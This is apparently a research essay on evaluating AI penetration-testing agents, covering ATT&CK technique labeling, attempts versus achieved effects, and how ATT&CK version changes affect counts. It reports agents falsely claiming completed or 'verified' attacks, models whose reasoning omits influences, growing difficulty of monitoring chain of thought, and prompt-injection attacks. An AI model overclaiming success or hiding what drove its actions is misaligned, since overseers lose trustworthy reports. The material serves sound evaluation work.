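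Accepting several labels works for truly ambiguous actions if the gold set separates labels that apply together from labels that are alternatives. For the SSH login, an evaluator could require T1021.004 and treat T1078 as optional. If a transcript shows that the agent obtained a password but not where it came from, either T1003 or T1552 could be correct, so a labeler that assigns both has assigned one too many. Long lists of accepted labels would make the test too easy, so each accepted label should need the same justification as a single gold label.

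Written rules prevent some disagreements. For agent transcripts, they could specify when an SSH login also counts as Valid Accounts, and whether a later action can change an earlier action's label when the two have no functional link. But high agreement under such rules partly reflects a shared convention. Two teams with opposite rules for Valid Accounts could each reach a kappa of 0.9, yet their technique counts could differ by one for many runs. Evaluators should therefore publish their rules along with the labels.

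Meng and colleagues had a language model write rules of this kind. The model reads groups of similar labeled sentences, describes what they have in common, and explains how each technique differs. For tools that gather credentials, for example, it associates T1003 with dumping credentials from memory and Credentials from Password Stores (T1555) with searching password stores. With these notes and a second classification step, Qwen3-32B's macro F1 on the expert sentences rose from 0.11 to 0.39, compared with 0.35 for GPT-5.2 without them. An F1 of 0.39 is still low, and because the notes come from labeled examples, the gain may not be due to clearer distinctions alone.

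Finally, a dataset can record uncertainty instead of removing it. Das and colleagues kept "partially supported" as a rating for six of the 138 labels that remained after review. If a dataset keeps every expert's original labels, an evaluator can also report a range. For example, if two of three experts add Valid Accounts to step 5, the evaluator can report ten to eleven techniques for the run. Three votes are too few to give a reliable probability for a single action, but votes across several hundred actions can show which techniques experts regularly confuse. An evaluator can then count those techniques as one group.

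## Does a failed attempt count as use of a technique?

A failed attempt counts as use of a technique if an evaluator wants to know what an agent tries to do, but not if they want to know what it can do. ATT&CK leaves the choice open, since its entry for the Linux password files covers adversaries who only try to dump them. A labeler should therefore record how far the agent got with each technique.

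### Four levels of evidence

Four levels are enough for most purposes. The table applies them to the eight-step run.

| Level | What the evidence must show | Techniques in the run | Removed at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planned | The agent said it would use the technique, or went further | 11 | |
| 2. Attempted | The agent issued a command to carry out the technique | 10 | Log clearing (T1685.006) |
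| 3. Executed | The command performed the intended operation | 8 | Password file dump (T1003.008), upload (T1048) |
| 4. Achieved | The attacker gained what the technique is meant to provide | 8 | None |

In step 3, Local Account Discovery (T1087.001) reached the top level, while T1003.008 reached only "attempted". One action can involve techniques at different levels, so each label needs its own level.

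The upload in step 8 also reached only "attempted", because the firewall blocked the connection before any data left. The upload program did run, but starting a program isn't enough for "executed". If it were, nearly every correctly typed command would qualify, and the level would add little information.

Every technique executed in this run was also achieved, but a small change to step 6 would alter that. Suppose the outside server no longer has the script and returns a "not found" page, which the download program saves under the script's name. The transfer has taken place, but the agent has no usable tool. Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) would then reach only "executed", leaving seven techniques at the top level.

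A technique is achieved when it has its own effect, whether or not the whole run reaches its goal. Archive via Utility (T1560.001) is achieved in step 7 once the archive exists, even though the documents never leave the network. If achievement depended on the run's goal, one blocked upload at the end could make most of the earlier techniques count as failed.

If L(t) is the highest level that technique t reaches anywhere in a run, the technique count at level k is

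C(k) = number of techniques t with L(t) ≥ k.

A retry can therefore raise a technique's level but never lower it.

Many agent failures are attempts that never execute. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) examines 200 transcripts of failed runs and identifies two kinds of failure. In one, the agent describes the right attack but issues a malformed command or gets a tool's syntax wrong. Such a failure counts as an attempt if the command still shows what the agent was trying to do. If the technique is clear only from the agent's reasoning, "planned" is the safer level.

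### How well models label failed attacks

Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether failure makes an attack harder to label. They compared the 181 scripted tests that ended in an error with the 166 that returned an exit status of zero, the number a program conventionally returns when it finishes without an error. The table shows HR@5 in percent for the local models with the retrieval prompt.

| Model | Technique: exited normally | Technique: failed | Exact sub-technique: exited normally | Exact sub-technique: failed |
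|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5 | 68.5 | 60.4 | 31.1 |
| gemma-4-31b | 68.7 | 62.4 | 40.5 | 23.3 |
| foundation-sec-8b | 52.4 | 49.7 | 36.6 | 32.6 |
| qwen3.5-9b | 55.9 | 45.0 | 28.3 | 16.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.6 | 46.6 | 36.8 | 26.0 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 42.4 | 34.8 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| deepseek-r1-32b | 38.0 | 36.5 | 16.2 | 7.8 |

Across the seven models and three prompts, HR@5 for techniques was 4.24 points lower on average for failed tests, though it was higher in 7 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt. For exact sub-techniques, all 21 combinations did worse on failed tests, by 11.26 points on average and by 29.29 points for gpt-oss-120b with retrieval.

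Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that the first part of an attack is often enough to identify its general purpose, but that telling similar sub-techniques apart requires the complete procedure. This is plausible, but the two groups contain different tests. Tests that need special permissions or unusual programs may also belong to sub-techniques that are harder to recognize. A cleaner experiment would run each test twice, once normally and once with a required program or permission removed.

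In both groups, these scores measure whether a model recognizes the attacker's intent, not whether it recognizes success, because a failed test keeps the label of the intended technique. A model that names T1003.008 for a refused read of /etc/shadow scores a hit, but it gets no credit for correctly determining that the attacker obtained no password hashes.

An exit status of zero also doesn't prove that an attack had its effect. For the command `cat /etc/shadow | head`, the shell by default reports the status of `head`, which is zero even when the system has refused to open the file. Many download programs also return zero after saving an error page. A command can also return an error after getting what the attacker wanted. The `cat` command in step 3 returns an error even though it prints the whole account list, and a search of the home directories can find a private key and still return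 an error because it couldn't open some folders. Exit status is useful for finding cases to check, but not for assigning the top two levels.

### How to check for an effect

The command's output is the easiest evidence to use, because it is already in the transcript. The account list in step 3 shows that account discovery worked, and a command prompt from the second host is good evidence that the login in step 5 worked. But `tar` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the archive in step 7 needs another check, such as a later listing that shows the file and its size.

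An evaluator who controls the target can inspect its state directly. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026), which studies attacks that turn agents against their users, does this for file deletion. It identifies the target file before the run and checks afterward whether that file is gone. Deleting an unrelated temporary file doesn't count, nor does preparing a chain of actions that could lead to the deletion.

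Planted tokens, often called flags, can show whether an attack that reads or steals data succeeded. *PACEbench* (2025) places a newly generated flag in a file or database entry, and the agent must retrieve and submit it. Because the flag is unique, an agent can't pass by falsely claiming success. In the eight-step run, a token in /etc/shadow would show whether the agent had read the file, and a token in the documents would show whether they had reached the outside server.

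A token still doesn't show how the agent obtained it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* examines 1,435 attempts at hacking challenges by six models. Its method finds the first action that exploits the target and checks whether the flag appeared afterwards. Only 62% to 87% of recovered flags, depending on the benchmark, came from a verified exploit. In other cases, the flag was exposed, or the agent worked it out or remembered it. Requiring a verified exploit lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%.

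The study also tested a detector that used only the command that first revealed the flag. It had an F1 of 0.28 and could hardly separate supported flags from unsupported ones. The same command can be real analysis of a program or a lucky look at an exposed flag, depending on what came before it. A labeler therefore needs the preceding actions both to judge success and to choose a technique.

### Milestones in RangeFactory

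In longer attacks, an evaluator can check progress at several points. In the practice networks that Jiang and colleagues built with RangeFactory, the attack path runs through three vulnerable machines, each with a hidden objective. Where the vulnerability lets an attacker read data, the objective can be a planted marker. Otherwise, a separate program checks whether a particular change occurred on the target and who caused it. An agent's claim of success doesn't count without that change. The program records the turn at which the agent first completes each objective and never shows the agent these records.

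The resulting 5,541 trajectories include failures as well as successes. The percentages show how far the agents got.

| Information given to the agent | Trajectories | All three objectives | One or two | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack guides | 1,148 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Network map, vulnerabilities and required credentials | 2,215 | 55.7% | 18.0% | 26.3% |
| Network map | 1,095 | 19.9% | 32.6% | 47.5% |
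| Entry address and goal only | 1,083 | 15.1% | 31.2% | 53.7% |

The guided runs all succeeded because the team kept only networks in which a guided attack had worked. Excluding those runs, about 37% of the trajectories reached all three objectives. About 1,090 trajectories ended after one or two objectives. A pass-or-fail score would count these the same as runs that achieved nothing, although the agent had taken over at least one machine in each.

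These records are a good starting point for testing whether a labeler can tell attempts from effects, but they don't contain correct technique labels. They are also coarse, because three milestones can't determine the level of each tool call in a run. Kimi-K3, which produced all the unguided trajectories, made a median of 138 calls per run in the main evaluation when given the fullest information short of a guide. A milestone shows that some preceding sequence of actions worked, but the evaluator still has to find the actions responsible.

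Jiang and colleagues also removed 73 runs interrupted by broken infrastructure but kept runs in which the agent itself failed. A labeler should make the same distinction. A scan that fails because the evaluator's network is down isn't evidence about the agent, while a scan blocked by a firewall shows that the defense worked. Both scans are attempts, so the labeler should record the reason for failure in a separate field.

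### When the target's responses are misleading

Output is reliable evidence only if the target's responses are genuine. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what penetration-testing agents do when some responses have been altered. They put a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between each agent and a deliberately insecure shopping website. The proxy passed on the agent's requests unchanged but altered some of the website's replies.

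One test used SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into an input field. The injection bypassed the login, and the website's server returned an administrator's access token. The agent never received the token and instead got a message that the email or password was invalid. The technique was therefore executed but not achieved, though a labeler with only the transcript would call it a failed attempt.

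Chen and colleagues tested five models with genuine and altered replies in 450 runs. They counted a finding as verified only if the agent obtained the evidence and reported the vulnerability, and the transcript supported the report. With altered replies, the verified rate for SQL injection fell from 44% to 0%, and the agents took a median of 14 more actions, many of them repeats. Hiding a success can therefore add attempts without adding any achieved techniques.

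Poor judgment alone doesn't explain the fall to zero, because the proxy altered every reply that matched its SQL injection rules and left the agents few ways to find the truth. In a test with access tokens that exposed a password hash, the proxy altered only the first matching reply, and the verified rate fell less, from 84.0% to 58.7%. In 45 runs with altered replies, an agent still obtained the evidence, and 44 of those runs ended in a supported report.

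Agents can also claim success without evidence. In one run with altered replies, Qwen3.7-Max tried many injection attacks and never received proof that any had worked. Its final report listed an ordinary wildcard search as verified SQL injection, despite instructions to separate verified findings from suspected ones. This single case doesn't show how common the error is, but it is reason enough not to accept the word "verified" in an agent's report as evidence for the top level.

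ATOBench hides real successes but doesn't test targets that fake success, as honeypots routinely do. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026), an agent that appears to have broken into a machine must use a detection tool to help decide whether the access is genuine. If the second host in the eight-step run were a honeypot, step 5 could produce a normal prompt and an exit status of zero without giving the agent access to the real network. An evaluator who set up the range knows which machines are decoys, but someone labeling a real intrusion may need the defender's records to identify them.

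### When to count attempts and when to count effects

Attempts are the right measure of propensity, an agent's tendency to take harmful actions when it has the opportunity. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) count how often coding agents try to run a harmful command hidden in their instructions, and break the results down by ATT&CK tactic. Such a command may fail because a program is missing or a file permission blocks it, but the agent was still willing to run it.

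Detection tests should also include attempts, since defenders want an alarm when someone tries to read /etc/shadow, before anyone succeeds. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that technique labels are still useful to analysts responding to an attack that is in progress or blocked by a defense. But an attempt tests an alarm only if it reaches the point the alarm monitors. If the upload program in step 8 isn't installed, nothing tries to connect, so a network alarm that stays silent hasn't missed anything.

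A claim that an agent can carry out a technique needs evidence that the technique had an effect. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports attempts and success rates for agents in hacking competitions where teams attack and defend at the same time.

| Technique | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application | 18 | 33.3% |
| T1083 File and Directory Discovery | 12 | 25.0% |
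| T1552.001 Credentials In Files | 8 | 37.5% |
| T1221 Template Injection | 3 | 66.7% |
| T1548.001 Setuid and Setgid | 1 | 100.0% |

These rates imply 15 successes in 42 attempts. Each technique worked at least once, so the technique count is five whether the evaluator counts attempts or successes. A count over many runs can therefore hide a low success rate. The rate is uncertain when attempts are few. T1548.001 succeeded in its only attempt, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 20.7% to 100%. The rate also depends on how success is defined. Listing files rarely fails as a command, so the 25% for T1083 probably reflects whether the search led to something useful.

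A large number of attempted techniques can be a sign that an agent is struggling. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, whose technique labels come mostly from catalogs other than ATT&CK, agents used a median of nine techniques on the Cybench benchmark and recovered 36% of the flags, compared with a median of 6.5 techniques and 86% of the flags on CTFTiny. The benchmarks contain different challenges, so this doesn't show that using more techniques causes failure. The agents probably tried more techniques on Cybench because earlier ones hadn't worked.

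RangeFactory applies the strictest rule. To determine which attacks can follow one another, it uses only abilities that a test has confirmed on the compromised machine, such as reaching another part of the network. It treats an ability as background information if an agent only inferred it or if it appears only in documentation. Jiang and colleagues likewise treat ATT&CK labels as descriptions that can't substitute for a confirmed ability.

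Even a confirmed effect shows an agent's capability only under the conditions of the test, and a failed attempt can understate that capability. In the eight-step run, the agent tried once to upload the archive, and the firewall blocked it. The agent might have succeeded through another port or on a network that allowed the connection. An evaluator can report that the agent attempted exfiltration once and failed, but can't conclude from one blocked connection that the agent is incapable of it.

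## Should labels rest on what the agent says or on what it does?

Evaluators should base labels on an agent's actions and use its stated reasoning only to choose between techniques that fit the same action. The reasoning often reveals a purpose that isn't clear from the command. But agents announce actions they never take, and models don't always mention what influenced them.

### The case for each source

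The scan in step 2 of the eight-step run fits both Network Service Discovery (T1046) and Remote System Discovery (T1018). If the agent wrote before the scan that it wanted to find other machines, the labeler has a reason to add T1018. Research on detecting misbehavior also supports reading the reasoning. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language models as evaluators of agents, cites a 2025 experiment in which monitors that read a model's reasoning far outperformed monitors that saw only its actions and outputs.

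But reasoning can also mislead a labeler, as with the log clearing that the agent announces before step 7 and never carries out. There, the labeler can tell from the future tense that the clearing was still only a plan. Agents also claim to have finished work they never did, which *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) calls "execution hallucinations". *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the actual state of the software they were working on. The worst false-success rate on one benchmark was 79%, for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to use its reasoning to argue that the task was complete instead of checking.

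An evaluator can test such claims against a record of what happened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that review files. A program records which files' contents reached the agent, and Claude Opus 4.8 compares that record with the agent's final report. A run counts as overclaiming if the agent says it read certain files in full but never opened at least one of them and doesn't disclose this. For an intrusion, the evaluator would similarly look for a command that carried out each technique the agent claims to have used. *GroundEval* (2026) scores agents only on observable traces, so its results don't depend on whether the agent's stated reasoning is faithful.

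### Human attackers seen through network alerts

A labeler that has only machine records can lose information about an attack, as an experiment with human attackers shows. In *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights*, Hans, Marsella and colleagues used data from a two-day exercise in which security professionals attacked a simulated company network. The attackers kept notes on their actions, tools and goals. Suricata, a program that watches network traffic for signs of attack, logged alerts and connections. The traffic was encrypted, so the logs showed its timing, volume and endpoints but not its contents.

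A language model read the log entries in order and kept a running summary of the current action. For each entry, it decided whether the action was continuing or a new one had begun. It then compared each action with ATT&CK entries and proposed techniques. For each attacker, the researchers checked the resulting tactics against those a model had inferred from the notes.

Precision was high, but recall was lower and varied more between attackers. The two sources agreed closely on Reconnaissance and Lateral Movement. Persistence, Command and Control, and Exfiltration appeared more often in the labels from the notes, while Collection appeared more often in the labels from the alerts. Detection rates were above 90% for early phases visible on the network, but dropped sharply for later phases and for activity inside a machine. Much of the missed activity was credential theft and commands run on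 individual hosts.

The labels from the notes aren't ground truth, because a model produced them and the attackers may have left things out. Hans and colleagues suggest that attackers often considered collection trivial, so they may not have noted it, and some of the extra Collection labels may be correct. The notes revealed both the attacker's purpose and more of the attack, so the experiment can't show how much each helped. An agent's transcript already contains the commands that Suricata couldn't see, so the agent's reasoning should help a labeler less than the attackers' notes did here.

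### Labels from source code

Source code shows what a program can do, but not which parts ran. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, by Tan, Brierley and colleagues, re-created seven attacks that reach victims through the software they install. Operators issued some of the commands through Mythic, an open-source framework for controlling compromised machines, and the researchers kept Mythic's ATT&CK tags for those commands. To label the malicious programs, GPT-5.1 read their source code and listed every technique that the code referenced, implied or was likely to use.

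That broad instruction favored recall, so two researchers reviewed the results independently. They checked precision by looking for specific code behind each technique, such as a call that runs a system command, and removed techniques that had none. They checked recall by comparing the code with the recorded attack steps to find techniques that GPT-5.1 had missed. Most of their disagreements concerned sub-techniques or code that could serve two purposes. The researchers don't report how many labels they removed or added, so the study gives no accuracy figure for GPT-5.1.

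The reviewed labels cover 161 different techniques, although the seven attacks had only 47 recorded steps. The techniques listed for each attack add up to 504, or almost 11 per step. A step can involve several techniques, but the precision review checked whether a behavior was in the code, not whether it ran. Some labels also describe preparation, such as Obtain Capabilities (T1588), which appears in all seven attacks.

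The victims' telemetry had the opposite problem, because ten of the 47 steps left no direct trace. Nine of those ran only in memory, and the contents of the other were encrypted. Only six of the 16 steps in discovery, collection and credential access left a trace, and all 16 took place after the break-in. An agent's transcript would normally include the commands for such steps, so "what the agent does" should mean its tool calls as well as their effects on the target. For the script downloaded in step 6, a labeler should assign the techniques in its code only if there is evidence that the agent ran the relevant part.

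### How faithful is stated reasoning?

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it answers or acts. It is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should acknowledge the hint.

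Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own earlier answer and 79.4% for hints presented as stolen information.

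An earlier study with the same six types of hint found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps partly because the new hints were more explicit. The rates also depend on the scoring method. The overall rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted any matching keyword and sent only the remaining cases to other models, gave 82.6%. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. A model can mention the professor without admitting that the opinion changed its answer.

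*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an unmentioned hint may be a sign of incomplete reasoning rather than unfaithful reasoning. This matters for labeling because an incomplete account leaves the labeler without the agent's purpose, while a false one can lead it to the wrong technique. But the paper's evidence is weak, because the model it used to detect mentions of hints had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.

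Poker is a closer comparison to agents because each decision leads to an action. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models state a decision under a fixed heading and then act on it. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a simple program extracted the decision from the free text instead, the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, because the models often mentioned several options before choosing one and the program picked the wrong one.

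A technique labeler could make the same mistake. If an agent writes, "I could guess the password, but I'll look for a key first," the labeler should not assign Brute Force (T1110).

The models' decisions followed less reliably from their reasons. In one example, Haiku correctly stated a rule that required it to raise, then decided to call because its hand seemed weak. Such misapplied rules made up about a third of the errors that Wang could classify for Haiku, but only 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. A statement right before a tool call may therefore be a good guide to what the agent is about to do, but a less reliable guide to why. The low mismatch rates also apply only to decisions that the models carried out immediately. The agent planned to clear the logs later, and it could forget or change that plan before then.

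None of these experiments tested ATT&CK labels, and an acknowledgment rate of 70% on exam questions doesn't mean that 30% of an agent's stated purposes are false. Still, the results are a reason to measure how much a labeler depends on the agent's reasoning.

Results from older models may also overstate how easy it is to monitor newer models' reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) found that the reasoning of several frontier models was easy to follow and largely complete. Since then, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all reported signs that the reasoning of some frontier models is harder to monitor, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

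### Summaries and self-assigned labels

Evaluators may receive only a summary of an agent's reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to withhold the full text, since competitors could train models on it and it can contain dangerous information. A summary can change a label by making a plan look like an action. For example, the agent might write, "When I'm done, I'll clear the logs," and the summary might read, "Archiving documents and clearing logs." Summaries can also help by leaving out options the agent rejected, but the labeler can't tell what is missing.

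By Young's rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of their answers to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. An answer isn't a summary of the reasoning, but the gap shows how much text written for a reader can leave out. A transcript should therefore state whether its reasoning is complete, summarized or absent. Otherwise, a difference between two agents' labels may come from how much of the reasoning their developers chose to release.

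Another problem is that a labeler could copy a technique identifier from the agent's own message instead of judging the command. Before step 7, for example, an agent might write, "Now for exfiltration, T1048," although the command only packs the documents into an archive. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found a similar weakness in language models that judge whether a task is complete. They treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. But removing such messages isn't enough to make a judge accurate. On a second benchmark, where agents wrote no closing messages, the best judge could hardly tell real successes from false ones.

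Evaluators should store an agent's own technique names in a separate field and mask them in the transcript before labeling. They can also test the labeler by replacing a correct name with a wrong one in copies of the transcript. If the labels change, the labeler is relying on what the agent says.

### Labeling each transcript twice

To measure how much the agent's reasoning affects the labels, an evaluator can label every transcript in two passes. In the first, the labeler sees the commands, their output and the surrounding actions, but not the agent's reasoning or final report. The evaluator should also hide comments inside scripts, since a comment like `# steal documents` is also the agent's account of its purpose. In the second pass, the labeler sees the reasoning but not its own earlier answers. Everything else stays the same, including the model, the instructions and the ATT&CK version.

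The table shows where the two passes might differ on the eight-step run. For step 4, we assume the command lists every file in the home directories, so the purpose of the search isn't obvious.

| Step | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible | Effect of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T1046 | T1046, T1018 | Adds a technique that also fits the scan |
| 4 | T1083 File and Directory Discovery | T1552.004 Private Keys | Replaces a general label with a more specific one |
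| 7 | T1560.001 | T1560.001, T1685.006 | Adds log clearing, which never happened |

If the other five steps get the same labels both times, the first pass yields ten techniques and the second yields twelve, with nine in common. An evaluator should report all three numbers and list the differences. In the final labels, the reasoning can justify T1018 and T1552.004, because the agent took actions that fit them, but not T1685.006, because the agent ran no command for it.

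Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the evaluator should repeat the first pass to measure this variation. If two identical passes disagree on 6% of actions, and passes with and without reasoning disagree on 8%, the reasoning has little measurable effect.

When the two passes disagree, deciding which is right requires expert labels, but experts who have read the agent's reasoning will tend to favor the second pass. If the gold set marks the labels that depend on that reasoning, the evaluator can score them separately.

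AI developers already make similar comparisons when they test monitors, which are systems for detecting harmful behavior. Davies and Bearman recommend testing monitors with actions only, reasoning only, and both, and Google DeepMind reports results for all three. For technique labels, a reasoning-only pass would be optional, but it could show which techniques an agent discusses without trying them.

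The first pass is the better basis for comparing agents because it doesn't depend on how much of their reasoning is available. It also allows comparisons with human intruders, who rarely leave a record of their reasoning.

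## What changes when ATT&CK itself changes?

A new version of ATT&CK can make a correct label out of date. Version 19, which MITRE released in April 2026, replaced the identifiers for several common actions, including disabling a security tool. Anyone comparing labels from different versions therefore has to convert them to one version first. A program can convert most labels, but a person or a model has to reread the agent's action to convert the rest.

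### How MITRE versions the catalog

MITRE publishes smaller releases between the major ones. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026), the summary file for v19.2, lists only patches to six techniques. Major releases differ greatly in how much they affect labels. In July 2020, v7 introduced sub-techniques and cut the number of Enterprise techniques from 266 to 156, as MITRE reported at the time. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reports that the biggest changes in v18 were to guidance on detecting attacks.

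Each technique also has its own version number. MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2019), the entry for T1497, is at version 2.0. Major changes raise the first digit, minor changes raise the second, and patches, such as typo corrections, change neither.

Four kinds of change matter for labels.

| Change | What MITRE does | Effect on old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Creates a new technique | An action labeled "no technique" may now have one |
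| Revocation | Replaces a technique with another | The label needs a new identifier |
| Deprecation | Retires a technique without a replacement | The label has no direct equivalent |
| Redefinition | Keeps the identifier but changes its meaning | The label may be wrong although the identifier is still valid |

MITRE's changelogs list redefinitions as major or minor version changes, together with edits that don't affect any label, so a program can't find redefinitions from the change type alone. MITRE can also restore a deprecated technique, as it did in v20 with the Mobile technique Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in v11.

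### The split of Defense Evasion

Before v19, the tactic Defense Evasion (TA0005) covered both hiding from defenses and breaking them. In v19, MITRE split it by the attacker's intent into two tactics. Stealth covers hiding that leaves security controls and monitoring intact, and Defense Impairment (TA0112) covers disabling or weakening defenses. Stealth kept the identifier TA0005, so an old TA0005 label still looks valid even though the identifier now has a narrower meaning.

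Most techniques changed tactic but kept their identifiers, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a guide from D3 Security, which sells security automation. Masquerading, for example, is still T1036 but now belongs to Stealth. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that a smaller number moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation.

D3 Security also reports that some techniques belong to both new tactics. But Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, which reproduces the v20 matrix for students, lists 31 techniques under Stealth and 18 under Defense Impairment, with none under both. A lookup table can therefore usually supply the new tactic if the old label includes a technique. If the label is only "Defense Evasion", someone has to check whether the agent was hiding its activity or impairing defenses.

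The largest renumbering affected Impair Defenses (T1562). MITRE merged it with two of its sub-techniques, Indicator Blocking (T1562.006) and Disable or Modify Tools (T1562.001), to create T1685. The other sub-techniques got new identifiers. For example, changing the system firewall went from T1562.004 to T1686. Clearing Linux or Mac logs, which the agent planned in the eight-step run, went from T1070.002 to T1685.006. The other labels in that run are the same in v18 and v20.

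MITRE divided the old meaning of T1211 between two techniques. T1211, then called *Exploitation for Defense Evasion*, covered exploiting a flaw in security software either to disable the software or to get around it. T1211 is now called Exploitation for Stealth, and MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* (2026) covers disabling the software as T1687. The boundary is still unclear in places. An exploit that stops a logging program could fit either technique, because the new T1211 includes suppressing logs and T1687 includes weakening a defender's ability to detect attacks.

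### New techniques and campaigns involving AI

ATT&CK version 19 added Query Public AI Services (T1682), which covers using AI services to research targets, and Generate Content (T1683), which covers material such as phishing messages, whether or not AI produced it. T1683 doesn't cover malicious code, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*.

Labelers could apply T1682 too often in agent transcripts. If a person asks an agent running on a public model to research a company, the request itself arguably fits the definition. A labeler that applied the definition literally would assign T1682 to many transcripts because of how the agent works rather than what it did. A written rule could limit the label to runs where the agent consults a separate AI service.

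Version 20 added five techniques and four sub-techniques to the Enterprise matrix, including some that MITRE describes as "AI-focused and AI-enabled." Rees lists Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), both under Execution. In prompt injection, an attacker uses text to make a language model follow the attacker's instructions. "Direct" usually means that the text goes straight into the model's input, and "indirect" that it is hidden in something the model will read, such as a web page. Rees also lists Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696) with two sub-techniques, and one new sub-technique each under Stage Capabilities (T1608) and T1685.

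The prompt injection labels apply to attacks on AI systems. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's network and plants instructions in a document that the company's support chatbot will read. A labeler using ATT&CK v20 can label this Indirect Prompt Injection. A labeler using v19 might have been able to label only how the agent hid the text, since a v19 entry on invisible Unicode characters mentions their use in prompt injection. Ordinary network attacks keep their usual labels whether a person or a model carries them out. For example, a port scan is still T1046.

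Both versions also added campaigns, which are records of particular intrusions and the techniques used in them. Version 19 added an espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code, and version 20 added the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. In that breach, one attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against nine agencies, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability*. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Gambit that the attacker stole 195 million citizen records.

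When ATT&CK adds a campaign, its examples become part of the technique entries, though no identifiers change. A labeler that retrieves those entries may then label the same command differently. The examples also arrive late; v20 included the Mexican breach about eight months after it ended in mid-February 2026. If an agent invents a new kind of attack, a matching label could take at least that long to appear.

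### One action with two correct labels

Suppose an agent runs `systemctl stop clamav-daemon`, which stops an antivirus program on a Linux machine. Two labelers understand the command equally well, but one uses ATT&CK v18 and the other uses v20.

| | v18 | v20 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | T1562.001 Impair Defenses: Disable or Modify Tools | T1685 Disable or Modify Tools |
| Tactic | Defense Evasion (TA0005) | Defense Impairment (TA0112) |

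An agreement study would record complete disagreement, even if it gave partial credit for a shared parent technique, because the two labels have different parents (T1562 and T1685). If an evaluator merges the two labelers' datasets without converting the labels to the same ATT&CK version, the agent appears to have used two techniques when it did the same thing twice.

Discarding every identifier that isn't in v20 creates the opposite error. If the agent disabled a security tool only in the older runs, that technique disappears from the agent's count. Software can do this without an obvious warning. Elastic's security software shows which techniques an organization's detection rules cover, but Elastic notes that custom rules mapped to a deprecated technique don't appear there.

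Tactics are harder to merge because TA0005 exists in both versions but covers different techniques in each. A search for TA0005 finds actions that disabled tools only if they were labeled under the old version, and it also finds actions that hid something. Elastic describes this problem in stored security alerts, which keep the tactic they were created with, and suggests searching for both TA0005 and TA0112. That search finds all the actions that disabled tools, but it also returns those that hid something.

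Public resources also differ in which identifiers they use. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1562.001 Disable or Modify Tools* links the old identifier to a Google Cloud security control, while the Center's newer mappings use T1685 and its sub-techniques. A labeler that retrieves from both could receive two identifiers for the same action.

### Effects on technique counts

ATT&CK v19 has 222 Enterprise techniques and 475 sub-techniques, while v20 has 227 and 479. This changes coverage percentages very little. An agent that used ten techniques covered 4.5% of the techniques in v19 and 4.4% in v20. If sub-techniques are counted too, the totals are 697 and 706, and ten is about 1.4% of either. Version 7 had a much larger effect because it reduced the number of techniques from 266 to 156, which raised the share covered by ten techniques from 3.8% to 6.4%.

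Changes to the techniques can affect the numerator more. Suppose agent A disables an antivirus program and clears the system logs on a Linux machine. Agent B turns off event logging and changes the firewall on a Windows machine. The table counts parent techniques.

| Agent | v18 parent techniques | v18 count | v20 parent techniques | v20 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T1562, T1070 | 2 | T1685 | 1 |
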